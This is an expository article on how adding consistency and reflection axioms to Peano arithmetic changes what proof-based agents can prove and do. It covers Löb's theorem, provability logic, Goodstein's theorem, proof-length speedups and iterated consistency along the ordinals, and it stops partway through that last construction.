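# Trusting stronger consistency and reflection axioms to improve an agent's decisions

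## Background: formal theories and agents that act on proofs

A proof-based agent is a decision procedure that takes an action only if it can prove, in some fixed formal theory, that the action will have a good result. Its actions therefore depend on the theory's axioms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic fails to prove some true statements, including the statement that it is consistent. A designer can add that statement as a new axiom. The agent may then find proofs that did not exist before and take good actions it would otherwise have missed. But the original theory cannot prove the new axiom, so the designer has to trust it on other grounds.

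Logicians have studied adding consistency and reflection axioms to formal theories since the 1930s. Researchers in agent foundations, a small field that treats decision-makers as mathematical objects, took up the subject in the 2010s to learn how the extra axioms affect an agent's choices. Much of their work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

### Theories, proofs and truth

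A formal theory has a precisely specified language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A computer can recognise the axioms of every theory considered here, so it can check any proposed proof. "T ⊢ φ" means that the theory T proves the sentence φ.

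The usual starting point is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the usual logical symbols. A few axioms govern how the arithmetic symbols behave. The rest of PA's strength comes from induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the number after any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. PA has one induction axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many. Numbers can encode any finite object, so PA can also be used to reason about computer programs, which makes it useful for studying agents.

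A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥ (one can think of it as "0 = 1"). A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, because a contradiction is never true. The converse fails, and the standard example, an exercise in the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, so the enlarged theory is unsound. But the theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that no such proof exists if PA is consistent. The enlarged theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves of each particular number that it does not code such a proof. An agent reasoning in this theory would never derive a contradiction, but it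 would be relying on a false axiom.

Nearly all mathematicians take PA to be sound, and the results about proof-based agents assume it.

Logicians classify sentences by their quantifiers ("for all", "there is") to track how easily a false sentence can be detected. The lowest class contains statements that a computer can settle by checking finitely many cases. Putting quantifiers in front of these statements gives the classes Σn and Πn, where n is the number of alternating blocks of quantifiers. A Σ sentence begins with "there is", and a Π sentence begins with "for all".

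| Class | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an x with a checkable property | There is an odd perfect number. |
| Π1 | every x has a checkable property | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. |
| Σ2 | there is an x such that every y has a checkable relation to it | There is a number beyond which no twin primes occur. |
| Π2 | for every x there is a y with a checkable relation to it | Beyond every number there is a pair of twin primes. |

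PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because if a number with the stated property exists, the calculation that verifies it is a proof. PA may not prove a true Π1 sentence, because no finite amount of checking covers all the cases. However, a consistent theory that contains PA never proves a *false* Π1 sentence, since a counterexample would exist and the theory would prove that too, contradicting itself. A consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, and that axiom is a false Σ1 sentence.

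### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number. We can check mechanically whether the number p codes a PA proof of the sentence with code number s, and PA has a formula that expresses this relation. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of it gives a formula for provability. The usual notation for "φ is provable in PA" is □φ. So □⊥ is the Σ1 sentence meaning that PA proves a contradiction. Its negation, ¬□⊥, is a Π1 sentence meaning that PA is consistent, and is also written Con(PA).

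It is easy to confuse "PA ⊢ φ" with "□φ". The former is a claim that a logician makes about PA. The latter is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not prove. Three facts, the derivability conditions, connect them:

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because an actual proof of φ has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the final line, and PA can carry out this argument about code numbers. D3 is the argument for D1 carried out inside PA. It takes by far the most work to prove, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that a proof would run about a dozen pages.

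By the diagonal lemma, for any property that PA's language can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "this sentence has the property". Programmers achieve the same effect by writing a program that has access to its own source code.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, contains PA and has axioms that a computer can recognise, then T does not prove Con(T).

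Löb's theorem is stronger. It answers a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, whether a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable" is in fact provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, by proving more generally that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof assumes that PA ⊢ □φ → φ and uses the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA proves each of the following lines.

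1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from the left-to-right half of line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, the assumption.
8. □ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ, because line 8 is exactly the right-hand side of line 1.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by D1.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

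The assumption enters only at line 7. Everything before it is available for any φ whatever.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" only if it also proves φ. If PA is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that PA can prove it only in the trivial cases, where φ is already a theorem. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the theory's consistency, so a theory that proved its own consistency would, by Löb's theorem, prove ⊥.

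The restriction is harmless for much ordinary reasoning, because an agent that has a proof of φ can use φ directly without needing the principle that proofs are reliable. It needs the principle when it reasons about proofs it has not seen, such as those that a successor program will find and act on later. Switching theories does not help, because the same eleven-line argument works for any extension of PA with recognisable axioms, with the box read as provability in that extension. A stronger theory can prove that PA's proofs are reliable, but it cannot prove this about its own proofs.

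### Provability logic and the rank table

Writing out arguments about provability in arithmetic is tedious, and for many purposes there is a shortcut. Gödel-Löb logic, or GL, keeps only propositional logic and the box. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, the distribution principle D2, and a formal version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Its rules are that φ and φ → ψ together yield ψ, and that any theorem φ yields □φ. (D3 needs no axiom of its own because it follows from the others.)

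Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is the complete propositional theory of what PA can prove about its own provability. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained from it by substituting sentences for its letters and reading □ as provability in PA. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, meaning a computer can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. This can take a very long time in general, but for *letterless* formulas, which contain only ⊥, boxes and connectives, the time grows only polynomially with the formula's length, according to *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (2013). Many decision problems for proof-based agents reduce to letterless formulas, which can often be worked out by hand.

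Logicians interpret GL using finite collections of "worlds", some of which "see" others, where □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world it sees. No world sees itself, and if one world sees a second that sees a third, the first also sees the third. Arbital's *Provability logic* defines the rank of a world as the length of the longest chain of worlds leading down from it, so a world that sees nothing has rank 0. A letterless formula has the same truth value at all worlds of the same rank, so its truth values can be worked out in a table with one row per rank. In this table, **□φ is true at rank r if φ is true at all ranks below r**. Connectives such as "not" and "if … then" work row by row in the usual way.

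| Rank | ⊥ | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ | □¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 and above | false | false | true | false |

At rank 0 there are no lower ranks, so every formula that begins with □ is true there, including □⊥. Rank 0 behaves like a situation in which PA proves everything. From rank 1 on, □⊥ is false because it requires ⊥ to be true at rank 0, and ⊥ is false there. The column for ¬□⊥ reverses these values. In the last column, □¬□⊥ is true at rank 0 and false from rank 1 on, because ¬□⊥ is false at rank 0.

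A letterless formula is provable in PA if and only if its column is true in every row. The sentence ¬□⊥ is false at rank 0, so PA does not prove its own consistency. The columns for □⊥ and □¬□⊥ agree in every row, so PA proves that the two are equivalent, meaning that PA proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves a formalized version of Gödel's second theorem.

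Whether a formula is *true* depends instead on the value its column settles on. If □φ is false at some rank, then φ is false at a lower rank, so □φ stays false at all later ranks. Each box therefore changes value at most once, and every column settles. The settled value of ¬□⊥ is "true", which is right if PA is consistent. The proof that the method is right in general uses a normal form theorem, which Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, ranks among the oldest results of the subject. It says that every letterless formula is equivalent in GL to a combination, by "and", "or" and "not", of iterated consistency statements: PA is consistent, PA plus that statement is consistent, and so on. These statements all settle on "true" in the table, and they are all true if PA is sound.

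New axioms matter where the two readings differ. Adding ¬□⊥ to PA amounts to deleting the row for rank 0, since a formula then counts as provable if it is true at every rank from 1 upward.

### The simplest proof-based agent

A simple case is an agent with one possible action and one goal. Let A be the sentence "the agent acts" and G the sentence "the agent reaches the goal". The agent searches through all PA proofs for one of A → G, acts if one exists, and otherwise does nothing. In symbols, A ↔ □(A → G). This definition is circular, since A appears on both sides, but the diagonal lemma guarantees that a sentence satisfying it exists. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues treat agents of this general kind as formulas of arithmetic, and what an agent does depends on whether its formula is true of the natural numbers.

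Suppose a lamp lights exactly when the agent presses a button, and the goal is a lit lamp. Then PA easily proves A → G, so the agent presses the button. More generally, the agent acts only when PA proves A → G. If PA is sound, A → G is then true, so the agent achieves its goal whenever it acts.

In classical logic a conditional with a false first half is true, so if PA could prove that the agent does *not* press the button, it could also prove "if the agent presses, the lamp lights" or "if the agent presses, the agent becomes king", whatever the button does. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, show that this problem occurs when a proof search evaluates some other program. In their example the program always chooses "Low". Since PA proves that it never chooses "Med", PA also proves that choosing "Med" leads to the best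 outcome, and a search that considers "Med" before "High" recommends "Med", although "High" is better. An agent that evaluates its own action avoids this problem. If PA proved ¬A, it would prove A → G, and by D1 it would prove that it proves A → G, which is equivalent to A. PA would then prove both A and ¬A. So PA contains no proof that the agent abstains as long as PA is consistent, and even this simple agent depends on that consistency to behave well.

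No real machine could run the search as described, because to do nothing the agent must establish that no proof exists anywhere in an infinite list, and in general no computation can do that. Soares and Fallenstein accept this limitation because they intend the procedure as a definition of what it means to choose the best action, not as a practical algorithm. Readers of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a set of lecture notes by Patrick LaVictoire, raised the broader objection that intelligent agents may not work by deduction at all. LaVictoire replied that deterministic agents in formal systems are the cases one can prove theorems about, and called this "looking first under the streetlight". The hope is that the results will still hold when randomness and limited computing power are reintroduced.

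There is some evidence that agents with limited computing power can behave like the ideal agent. Barasz and colleagues note that variants of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length are well known, so an agent that searches only up to a large enough length behaves like one that can search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops such a variant for agents with limited resources. Neither work gives a reason to think that actual decision-makers, human or artificial, choose by searching for proofs, so much of the objection still applies to them. Assuming unlimited time is nevertheless useful for studying axioms, because if an agent that can search forever fails to act, the reason must be that its theory lacks the required proof, rather than that the agent was too slow to find it.

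Such failures are easy to construct. Suppose the lamp has a safety device that checks PA proofs one after another, forever, and cuts the power if it ever finds a proof of 0 = 1. The goal is now a lamp that lights and never goes out, so G holds exactly when the agent presses the button and PA is consistent. Pressing is plainly right. But if PA proved A → G, then by D1 it would also prove □(A → G), and therefore A and G. Since G includes the consistency of PA, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The proof the agent is looking for therefore does not exist, and the agent does not press the button.

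The rank table gives the same answer. At rank 0, the box in the agent's definition is true, so A is true, but G is false because ¬□⊥ is false. A → G is therefore false at rank 0, which makes A false at every higher rank.

The agent leaves the lamp off, even though it would have burned forever, because the agent lacks one true sentence that its designer almost certainly believes. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent theory the designer could write down instead would have similar gaps. This raises the questions of which true axioms such an agent is missing and how much they would improve its decisions.

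## Consistency statements and reflection principles, and what each adds

The agent that left the lamp off lacked a proof of Con(PA). If its designer adds Con(PA) to its axioms, the agent can immediately prove A → G, and it presses the button. Con(PA) is the weakest of a family of axioms that express different degrees of trust in PA's proofs. The stronger axioms let the agent prove statements that Con(PA) does not, but even Con(PA) shortens some proofs enormously.

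### The axioms

Let T be a theory that contains PA and has axioms a computer can recognise. The arithmetical sentence □_T φ means that T proves φ, and a box with no subscript still refers to PA.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Con(T) | ¬□_T ⊥ | T proves no contradiction. |
| Local reflection, Rfn(T) | □_T φ → φ, for each sentence φ | If T proves φ, then φ. |
| Uniform reflection, RFN(T) | ∀x (□_T φ(x) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x) | Whenever T proves that a particular number has the property φ, the number has it. |
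| Restricted uniform reflection, RFN_Γ(T) | the same, for formulas in a class Γ such as Σn or Πn | T is reliable about formulas of limited complexity. |
| Global reflection | ∀φ (□_T φ → True(φ)) | Every sentence that T proves is true. |

Con(T) is the instance of local reflection in which φ is ⊥, but it is equivalent to reflection for all Π1 sentences, in both the local and the uniform version. The equivalence holds because a consistent theory containing PA never proves a false Π1 sentence, and PA proves this. According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), an arithmetic much weaker than PA proves a close variant of the equivalence.

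Local and uniform reflection differ when T proves every instance of a general statement but not the statement itself. Local reflection lets us infer ∀x φ(x) from "T proves ∀x φ(x)", which doesn't help when T has no such proof. Uniform reflection lets us infer ∀x φ(x) from the weaker premise that T proves φ(x) for each number x, even if the proofs for different numbers have nothing in common. Local reflection is the special case of uniform reflection in which φ has no free variable.

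Both principles are schemes, meaning infinite lists with one axiom per formula, because arithmetic can't express "everything T proves is true" as a single sentence. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. For any fixed n, however, arithmetic has a formula that defines truth for Σn sentences, and another for Πn sentences. Restricted uniform reflection can therefore be a single sentence, which is how Łełyk and Walsh (2025) define it in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*.

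Global reflection covers all sentences at once by adding a symbol, True, to the language, along with axioms for it. With the usual axioms, global reflection implies every instance of uniform reflection, and how much more it implies depends on which of these axioms are used.

### Degrees of soundness

A theory T can be reliable about simple sentences but wrong about complicated ones, and logicians measure how far its reliability extends in two ways. T is Γ-sound if every sentence of the class Γ that T proves is true. T is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. For n = 0 this is ordinary consistency, because T already proves the true sentences that a finite calculation can settle.

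The two measures agree. Łełyk and Walsh record that a fragment of PA proves the following conditions equivalent, for every n:

- T is n-consistent.
- T is Σn-sound.
- T is Πn+1-sound.

If T proves a false Σn sentence, the negation of that sentence is a true Πn sentence that contradicts T, so T is not n-consistent. Conversely, if some true Πn sentence contradicts T, then T proves its negation, a false Σn sentence, so the first two conditions are equivalent. Now suppose T proves a false Πn+1 sentence, "for all x, σ(x)", where σ is a Σn formula. Then σ(k) is false for some number k, but T proves σ(k), so T is not Σn-sound. In the other direction, every Σn sentence is also a Πn+1 sentence (by adding an unused quantifier in front), so a Πn+1-sound theory is Σn-sound.

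The case n = 1 matters most for reasoning about programs. A Σ1 sentence can express that a program halts on a given input, and a Π2 sentence can express that it halts on every input. A 1-consistent theory never proves a false sentence of either kind. PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA) is consistent but not 1-consistent, since it proves that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually halts.

Each degree of n-consistency is a strictly stronger axiom than the one before. Let A be the sentence "PA is n-consistent", which is Πn+1, so ¬A is Σn+1. The axiom "PA is (n+1)-consistent" implies A. It also implies □¬A → ¬A, because it amounts to reflection for Σn+1 sentences. Together these imply that PA does not prove ¬A, so PA + A is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + A cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the stronger axiom.

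A similar argument shows that no single sentence can replace local reflection. Let A be any sentence consistent with PA. If PA + A proved □¬A → ¬A, it would prove that PA does not refute A, and hence its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So a designer who adds one true axiom, however strong, leaves some instance of local reflection unproved. The same holds for full uniform reflection, which includes local reflection.

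One could look for a weaker addition than Con(T). Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, studied computable rules that turn each finitely axiomatized theory into another and never give a stronger theory a weaker result. Walsh proved that, for sufficiently strong starting theories, such a rule either adds nothing or adds at least the theory's consistency. Weaker additions to particular theories exist, but no general rule of this kind produces them.

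### What a consistency axiom proves about programs

A Π1 sentence can be read as the claim that a program searching for a counterexample never halts. With Con(PA) as an axiom, a reasoner can prove some true claims of this kind that PA cannot, such as that a search for a contradiction in PA never halts.

The axiom can also concern a theory other than the reasoner's own. A lemma in *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles* (2013) shows that PA plus the n-consistency of a theory S proves every Πn+1 theorem of S. For example, with n = 0, if ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) proves an arithmetical Π1 sentence φ, then PA + Con(ZFC) also proves φ. This is because PA can verify by calculation that the ZFC proof exists, and Con(ZFC) implies that ZFC proves no false Π1 sentence. A reasoner can therefore obtain all the Π1 arithmetic of set theory without accepting any axiom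 about infinite sets.

Con(PA) helps much less in proving that a program halts on every input. Logicians usually make this precise by asking which functions a theory can prove total. A computable function is provably total in T if, for at least one program that computes it, T proves that the program halts on every input. The definition requires only one such program because, as Pudlák (2016) points out in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, any such function also has programs whose halting is harder to prove. For example, a program that doubles its input can be changed so that on input x it first checks all PA proofs of up to x symbols and loops forever if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the new program still doubles every number. PA cannot prove that it always halts, but PA + Con(PA) can.

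Con(PA) lets a reasoner prove that more *programs* always halt, but it adds no new provably total *functions*. The same is true of any other true Π1 axiom. Suppose PA, together with a true axiom of the form "every number passes a certain test", proves that the program P halts on every input. Then PA alone proves that, for every input, either P halts or some number fails the test. Let Q be a program that runs P while searching for a number that fails, and stops as soon as P halts or the search succeeds. PA proves that Q halts on every input. Since no number in fact fails the test, Q stops only when P halts, and it can then return P's answer. Q therefore computes the same function as P.

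Local reflection adds no new provably total functions either, although it is stronger than Con(PA). For any sentence φ, if PA proves φ, then it also proves □φ → φ. Otherwise, ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence that implies □φ → φ. Any proof that uses local reflection uses only finitely many instances, so a true Π1 axiom can replace them, and the argument about P and Q applies again.

Uniform reflection can prove more, even when restricted to Σ1 formulas. For example, "the program halts on input x" is a Σ1 formula with x as a free variable. If PA proves that for every x there is a PA proof that the program halts on x, then uniform Σ1-reflection implies that the program halts on every x.

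*Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) gives a short proof of a conservation theorem whose simplest case is that uniform Σ1-reflection proves no Σ2 sentence that local Σ1-reflection does not already prove. Every Π1 sentence is also Σ2, so the uniform version does not help prove that any more programs run forever. Its additional theorems begin at Π2, the class of claims that a program halts on every input.

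The principles therefore cannot all be ranked in order of strength. Full uniform reflection implies both uniform Σ1-reflection and full local reflection, and each of these implies Con(PA). But local reflection does not imply uniform Σ1-reflection, because only the latter yields new provably total functions. Uniform Σ1-reflection does not imply local reflection either, because it is equivalent to a single sentence, and no single sentence implies all of local reflection.

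### Goodstein's theorem

The best-known function that uniform Σ1-reflection proves total, and PA does not, comes from Reuben Goodstein's 1944 theorem. The theorem says that certain sequences of numbers, which grow enormous, always eventually reach zero.

To build such a sequence, write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents the same way, and so on until no number larger than 2 appears. For example, 266 is 2^8 + 2^3 + 2, which becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. To get the next term, replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and continue until the sequence reaches zero.

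The sequence starts at 4, written as 2^2. Replacing both 2s with 3s gives 3^3 = 27, and subtracting 1 gives the next term, 26.

| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
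| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The last digit falls by one at each step. Once it reaches zero, the next step borrows from a digit further left and resets the last digit to one less than the new base. The base therefore roughly doubles from one reset to the next, and the last digit is zero at bases 5, 11, 23, 47 and so on. After 402,653,210 doublings from base 5, every digit is zero. The base is then 3·2^402,653,211 − 1, which has more than 121 million decimal digits.

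The proof that every such sequence ends uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The infinite ordinals start with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then continue to ω·2 and, much later, ω² and ω^ω. In the last column of the table, ω replaces the base, so raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore decrease at every step. A strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is always finite, so the original sequence must end.

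For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches zero. One proof is the whole calculation. For the number 4 that is far too long to write out, but PA also has a shorter proof. The ordinals in these sequences all lie below ε₀, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1943 that PA can carry out induction along the ordinals up to any one of these towers, but not all the way to ε₀. The sequence from a given starting number stays below some tower, so PA can prove that it ends. Larger starting numbers need taller towers, which need induction on more complicated formulas, so no single PA proof of this kind covers every starting number.

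Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. The number of steps a sequence takes, as a function of its starting number, eventually outgrows every function that PA proves total.

Adding uniform Σ1-reflection to PA makes Goodstein's theorem provable. The method for constructing the separate proofs is simple enough for PA to verify, so PA proves "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches zero". Since "the sequence from m reaches zero" is a Σ1 formula in m, uniform Σ1-reflection then lets us conclude that the sequence from every m reaches zero, which is Goodstein's theorem.

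PA + Con(PA) does not prove Goodstein's theorem. If it did, the step-counting function would be provably total in PA + Con(PA), and therefore in PA, which it is not. The notation "PA+1" is ambiguous. In most work on proof-based agents it means PA + Con(PA), but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in their 2013 paper on "tiling" agents (agents that approve successors similar to themselves), use it for PA with uniform reflection, which does prove Goodstein's theorem.

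Whether an agent needs the stronger axiom depends on what it knows when it acts. Suppose it can start a machine that runs a Goodstein sequence and lights a lamp when the sequence ends. If the agent knows the starting number, it can prove in PA that the lamp will light, given unlimited time to search for the proof. If it must approve the machine before someone else picks the number, it needs the theorem that every Goodstein sequence ends, which neither PA nor PA + Con(PA) can prove.

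### Shorter proofs of old theorems

None of these axioms lets a reasoner prove that a particular computation halts if PA could not already prove it. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so any new Σ1 theorem that follows from an added axiom must be false. But an added axiom can make the proofs of theorems PA already proves much shorter.

Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. He considered a series of increasingly strong theories, in which Z1 is about numbers, Z2 is also about sets of numbers, Z3 is also about sets of those sets, and so on. He claimed that some theorems of each theory have far shorter proofs in the next, and that no computable function of the number of steps in the shorter proof gives an upper limit on the number of steps in the longer one.

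Gödel never gave a proof, as the logician Sam Buss recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski proved a version that counts symbols instead of steps. Rohit Parikh in 1973 and Jan Krajíček in 1989 proved the version that counts steps, but only for languages whose function symbols take a single argument, which rules out the usual symbols for addition and multiplication. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof without that restriction.

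Moving from Z1 to Z2 adds a great deal at once, but Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) showed in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* that one new axiom is enough to shorten proofs beyond any computable bound. Let α be a sentence such that T + ¬α is undecidable, meaning that no computer program can determine for every sentence whether it is a theorem of T + ¬α. Then there is no computable function f such that every theorem of T with a proof of n symbols in T + α has a proof of at most f(n) symbols in T.

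To prove this, suppose there were such an f, and take any sentence ψ. T + ¬α proves ψ exactly when T proves "α or ψ". In T + α, "α or ψ" has a very short proof, because it follows from the axiom α. So if T proves "α or ψ", it has a proof no longer than a bound we can compute from f. We could check every T-proof up to that length and so decide whether T + ¬α proves ψ, contradicting the assumption that T + ¬α is undecidable.

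Every consistent theory containing PA is undecidable, so the theorem applies to any new axiom that PA does not already prove, including Con(PA). The axiom need not be true. If PA is sound, ¬Con(PA) is false, yet adding it shortens some proofs just as dramatically. Shorter proofs are therefore no evidence that an axiom is true.

Carl (2014), in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms*, shows that under the same condition on α, no program can decide, for every proof in T + α, whether its conclusion is also provable in T. If such a program existed, we could list all the T + α proofs of up to n symbols, pick out those whose conclusions are theorems of T, and search for T-proofs of these conclusions. The length of the longest T-proof found would give the computable bound that Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski ruled out. So a designer who examines an agent's proof has no general method for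 telling whether the agent needed the added axiom to reach its conclusion.

### No contradiction in n symbols

The sentences "α or ψ" are artificial, and the theorem gives no bounds for any particular one. The best examples with definite bounds are finite versions of consistency. Let Con_T(n) be the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". If T is consistent, it can prove Con_T(n) for each n with a proof that checks every text of at most n symbols, but the number of such texts grows exponentially with n.

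Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a T-proof of Con_T(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T. His argument is a finite version of Gödel's and uses a sentence meaning "I have no T-proof of at most n symbols". If T is consistent, this sentence is true, and any T-proof of it must have more than n symbols. The sentence has a short proof from a finite consistency statement, so any T-proof of that statement must be long.

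Friedman also asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, and Pavel Pudlák proved in 1986 that they do for a wide class of theories, including PA. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998) explains the method. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for these. T can then prove that the axioms among them are true and that each rule of inference preserves truth, so no proof of that length ends in 0 = 1. For proof systems that allow one to name an object after proving that it exists, Pudlák showed that the shortest proof has at least about n/(log n)² symbols and, for many finitely axiomatized theories, at most about n, up to constant factors.

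With Con(T) as an axiom, Con_T(n) has a much shorter proof. Con(T) means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction, and Con_T(n) follows by substituting n. In binary, n has about log n digits, so the proof's length is proportional to log n. If n is 10^100, log n is about 332. Without the axiom, the lower bound on proof length in PA is around 10^95, again up to a constant factor.

The difference is larger for fast-growing functions. Let f be an increasing function that T proves total and whose values are easy to verify. Pudlák shows that any proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T has at least f(n)^δ symbols, for some δ > 0, while T + Con(T) still has a proof of length proportional to log n. PA proves the totality of functions that grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, so when T is PA, the saving can grow that fast too.

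Reflection can also give the same reduction in proof length. Pudlák shows that T can prove □_T Con_T(f(n)), the statement that T has a proof of Con_T(f(n)), in about log n symbols. The argument is that if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if T is consistent, it can prove the sentence by checking all the candidates. A reasoner restricted to T knows that the long proof exists but would still have to write it out to conclude Con_T(f(n)). With local reflection, it can infer Con_T(f(n)) from the existence of the proof in a single step.

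### Agents that can search only so far

Unlike the ideal agent in the lamp example, which can search forever, a real program must eventually stop searching. Blind search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, so finding a proof of length proportional to log n takes time polynomial in n, while finding one of n^ε symbols takes time exponential in n^ε. An axiom that adds no relevant theorems can therefore still change what the program does, by shortening a proof enough for the program to find it before it stops.

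The theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski limits how well extra search time can make up for leaving out a new axiom that the designer does not trust. Suppose an agent with the axiom searches all proofs of up to L symbols. An agent without it would need a search limit that grows faster than any computable function of L to find all the same theorems of PA.

Another cautious approach would be for the agent to keep reasoning in PA but check that PA + Con(PA) yields no contradiction among proofs short enough for the agent to use. This is also likely to take a lot of computation. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves the consistency of S, then S has no polynomial-length proofs of "T has no contradiction in n symbols". Proving the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to be easy. Some new axioms would be easier to check, though. Pudlák reports a theorem of Pavel Hrubeš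 that, for many finitely axiomatized theories S, there are true Π1 sentences that S cannot prove, but for which S has polynomial-length proofs that adding the sentence to S yields no contradiction in n symbols.

It is hard to tell from these theorems how much an agent would gain in practice. They guarantee that some proofs become much shorter, but the known examples are consistency statements and other sentences that logicians constructed for the purpose. Pudlák notes that researchers can prove lower bounds on proof length in strong theories only for artificial statements. He also considers it possible that an important open problem has no feasible proof in set theory but has one once the consistency of set theory is added as an axiom. Nobody has shown that proofs also become much shorter for the sentences an agent would typically need, such as "if I press the button, the lamp lights".

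## Repeating the step along the ordinals

Adding Con(PA) gets the agent past the lamp whose safety device searches for a contradiction in PA. If the lamp's maker then changes the device to search the proofs of PA + Con(PA), the agent is stuck again for the same reason. The designer can add the consistency of the new theory, but the maker can change the device again. In his doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing asked how much one can prove by repeating this step through the infinite ordinals. Surprisingly, the answer depends much more on how one writes down the number of repetitions than on the number itself.

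### From one round to infinitely many

PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with Con(PA+n). If PA is sound, then so is every theory in this sequence, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem each is stronger than the one before.

None of these theories helps with a safety device that searches the proofs of all the theories PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. To press that button, the agent needs a proof that every theory in the sequence is consistent. Pooling all their axioms gives PA+ω, which proves Con(PA+n) for each particular n but not the general statement "for every n, PA+n is consistent". That statement is equivalent to Con(PA+ω), because a contradiction in PA+ω would use only finitely many axioms and so would already be a contradiction in some PA+n. PA+ω cannot prove its own consistency. Adding Con(PA+ω) as an axiom gives PA+(ω+1), and an agent that reasons in this theory presses the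 button.

The construction continues in the same way. Every ordinal is 0, a successor α+1, or a limit such as ω or ω·2, which has smaller ordinals below it but no largest one among them. For any starting theory T there are three rules:

- T_0 is T.
- T_(α+1) is T_α together with Con(T_α).
- If λ is a limit, T_λ has all the axioms of the theories T_α with α below λ.

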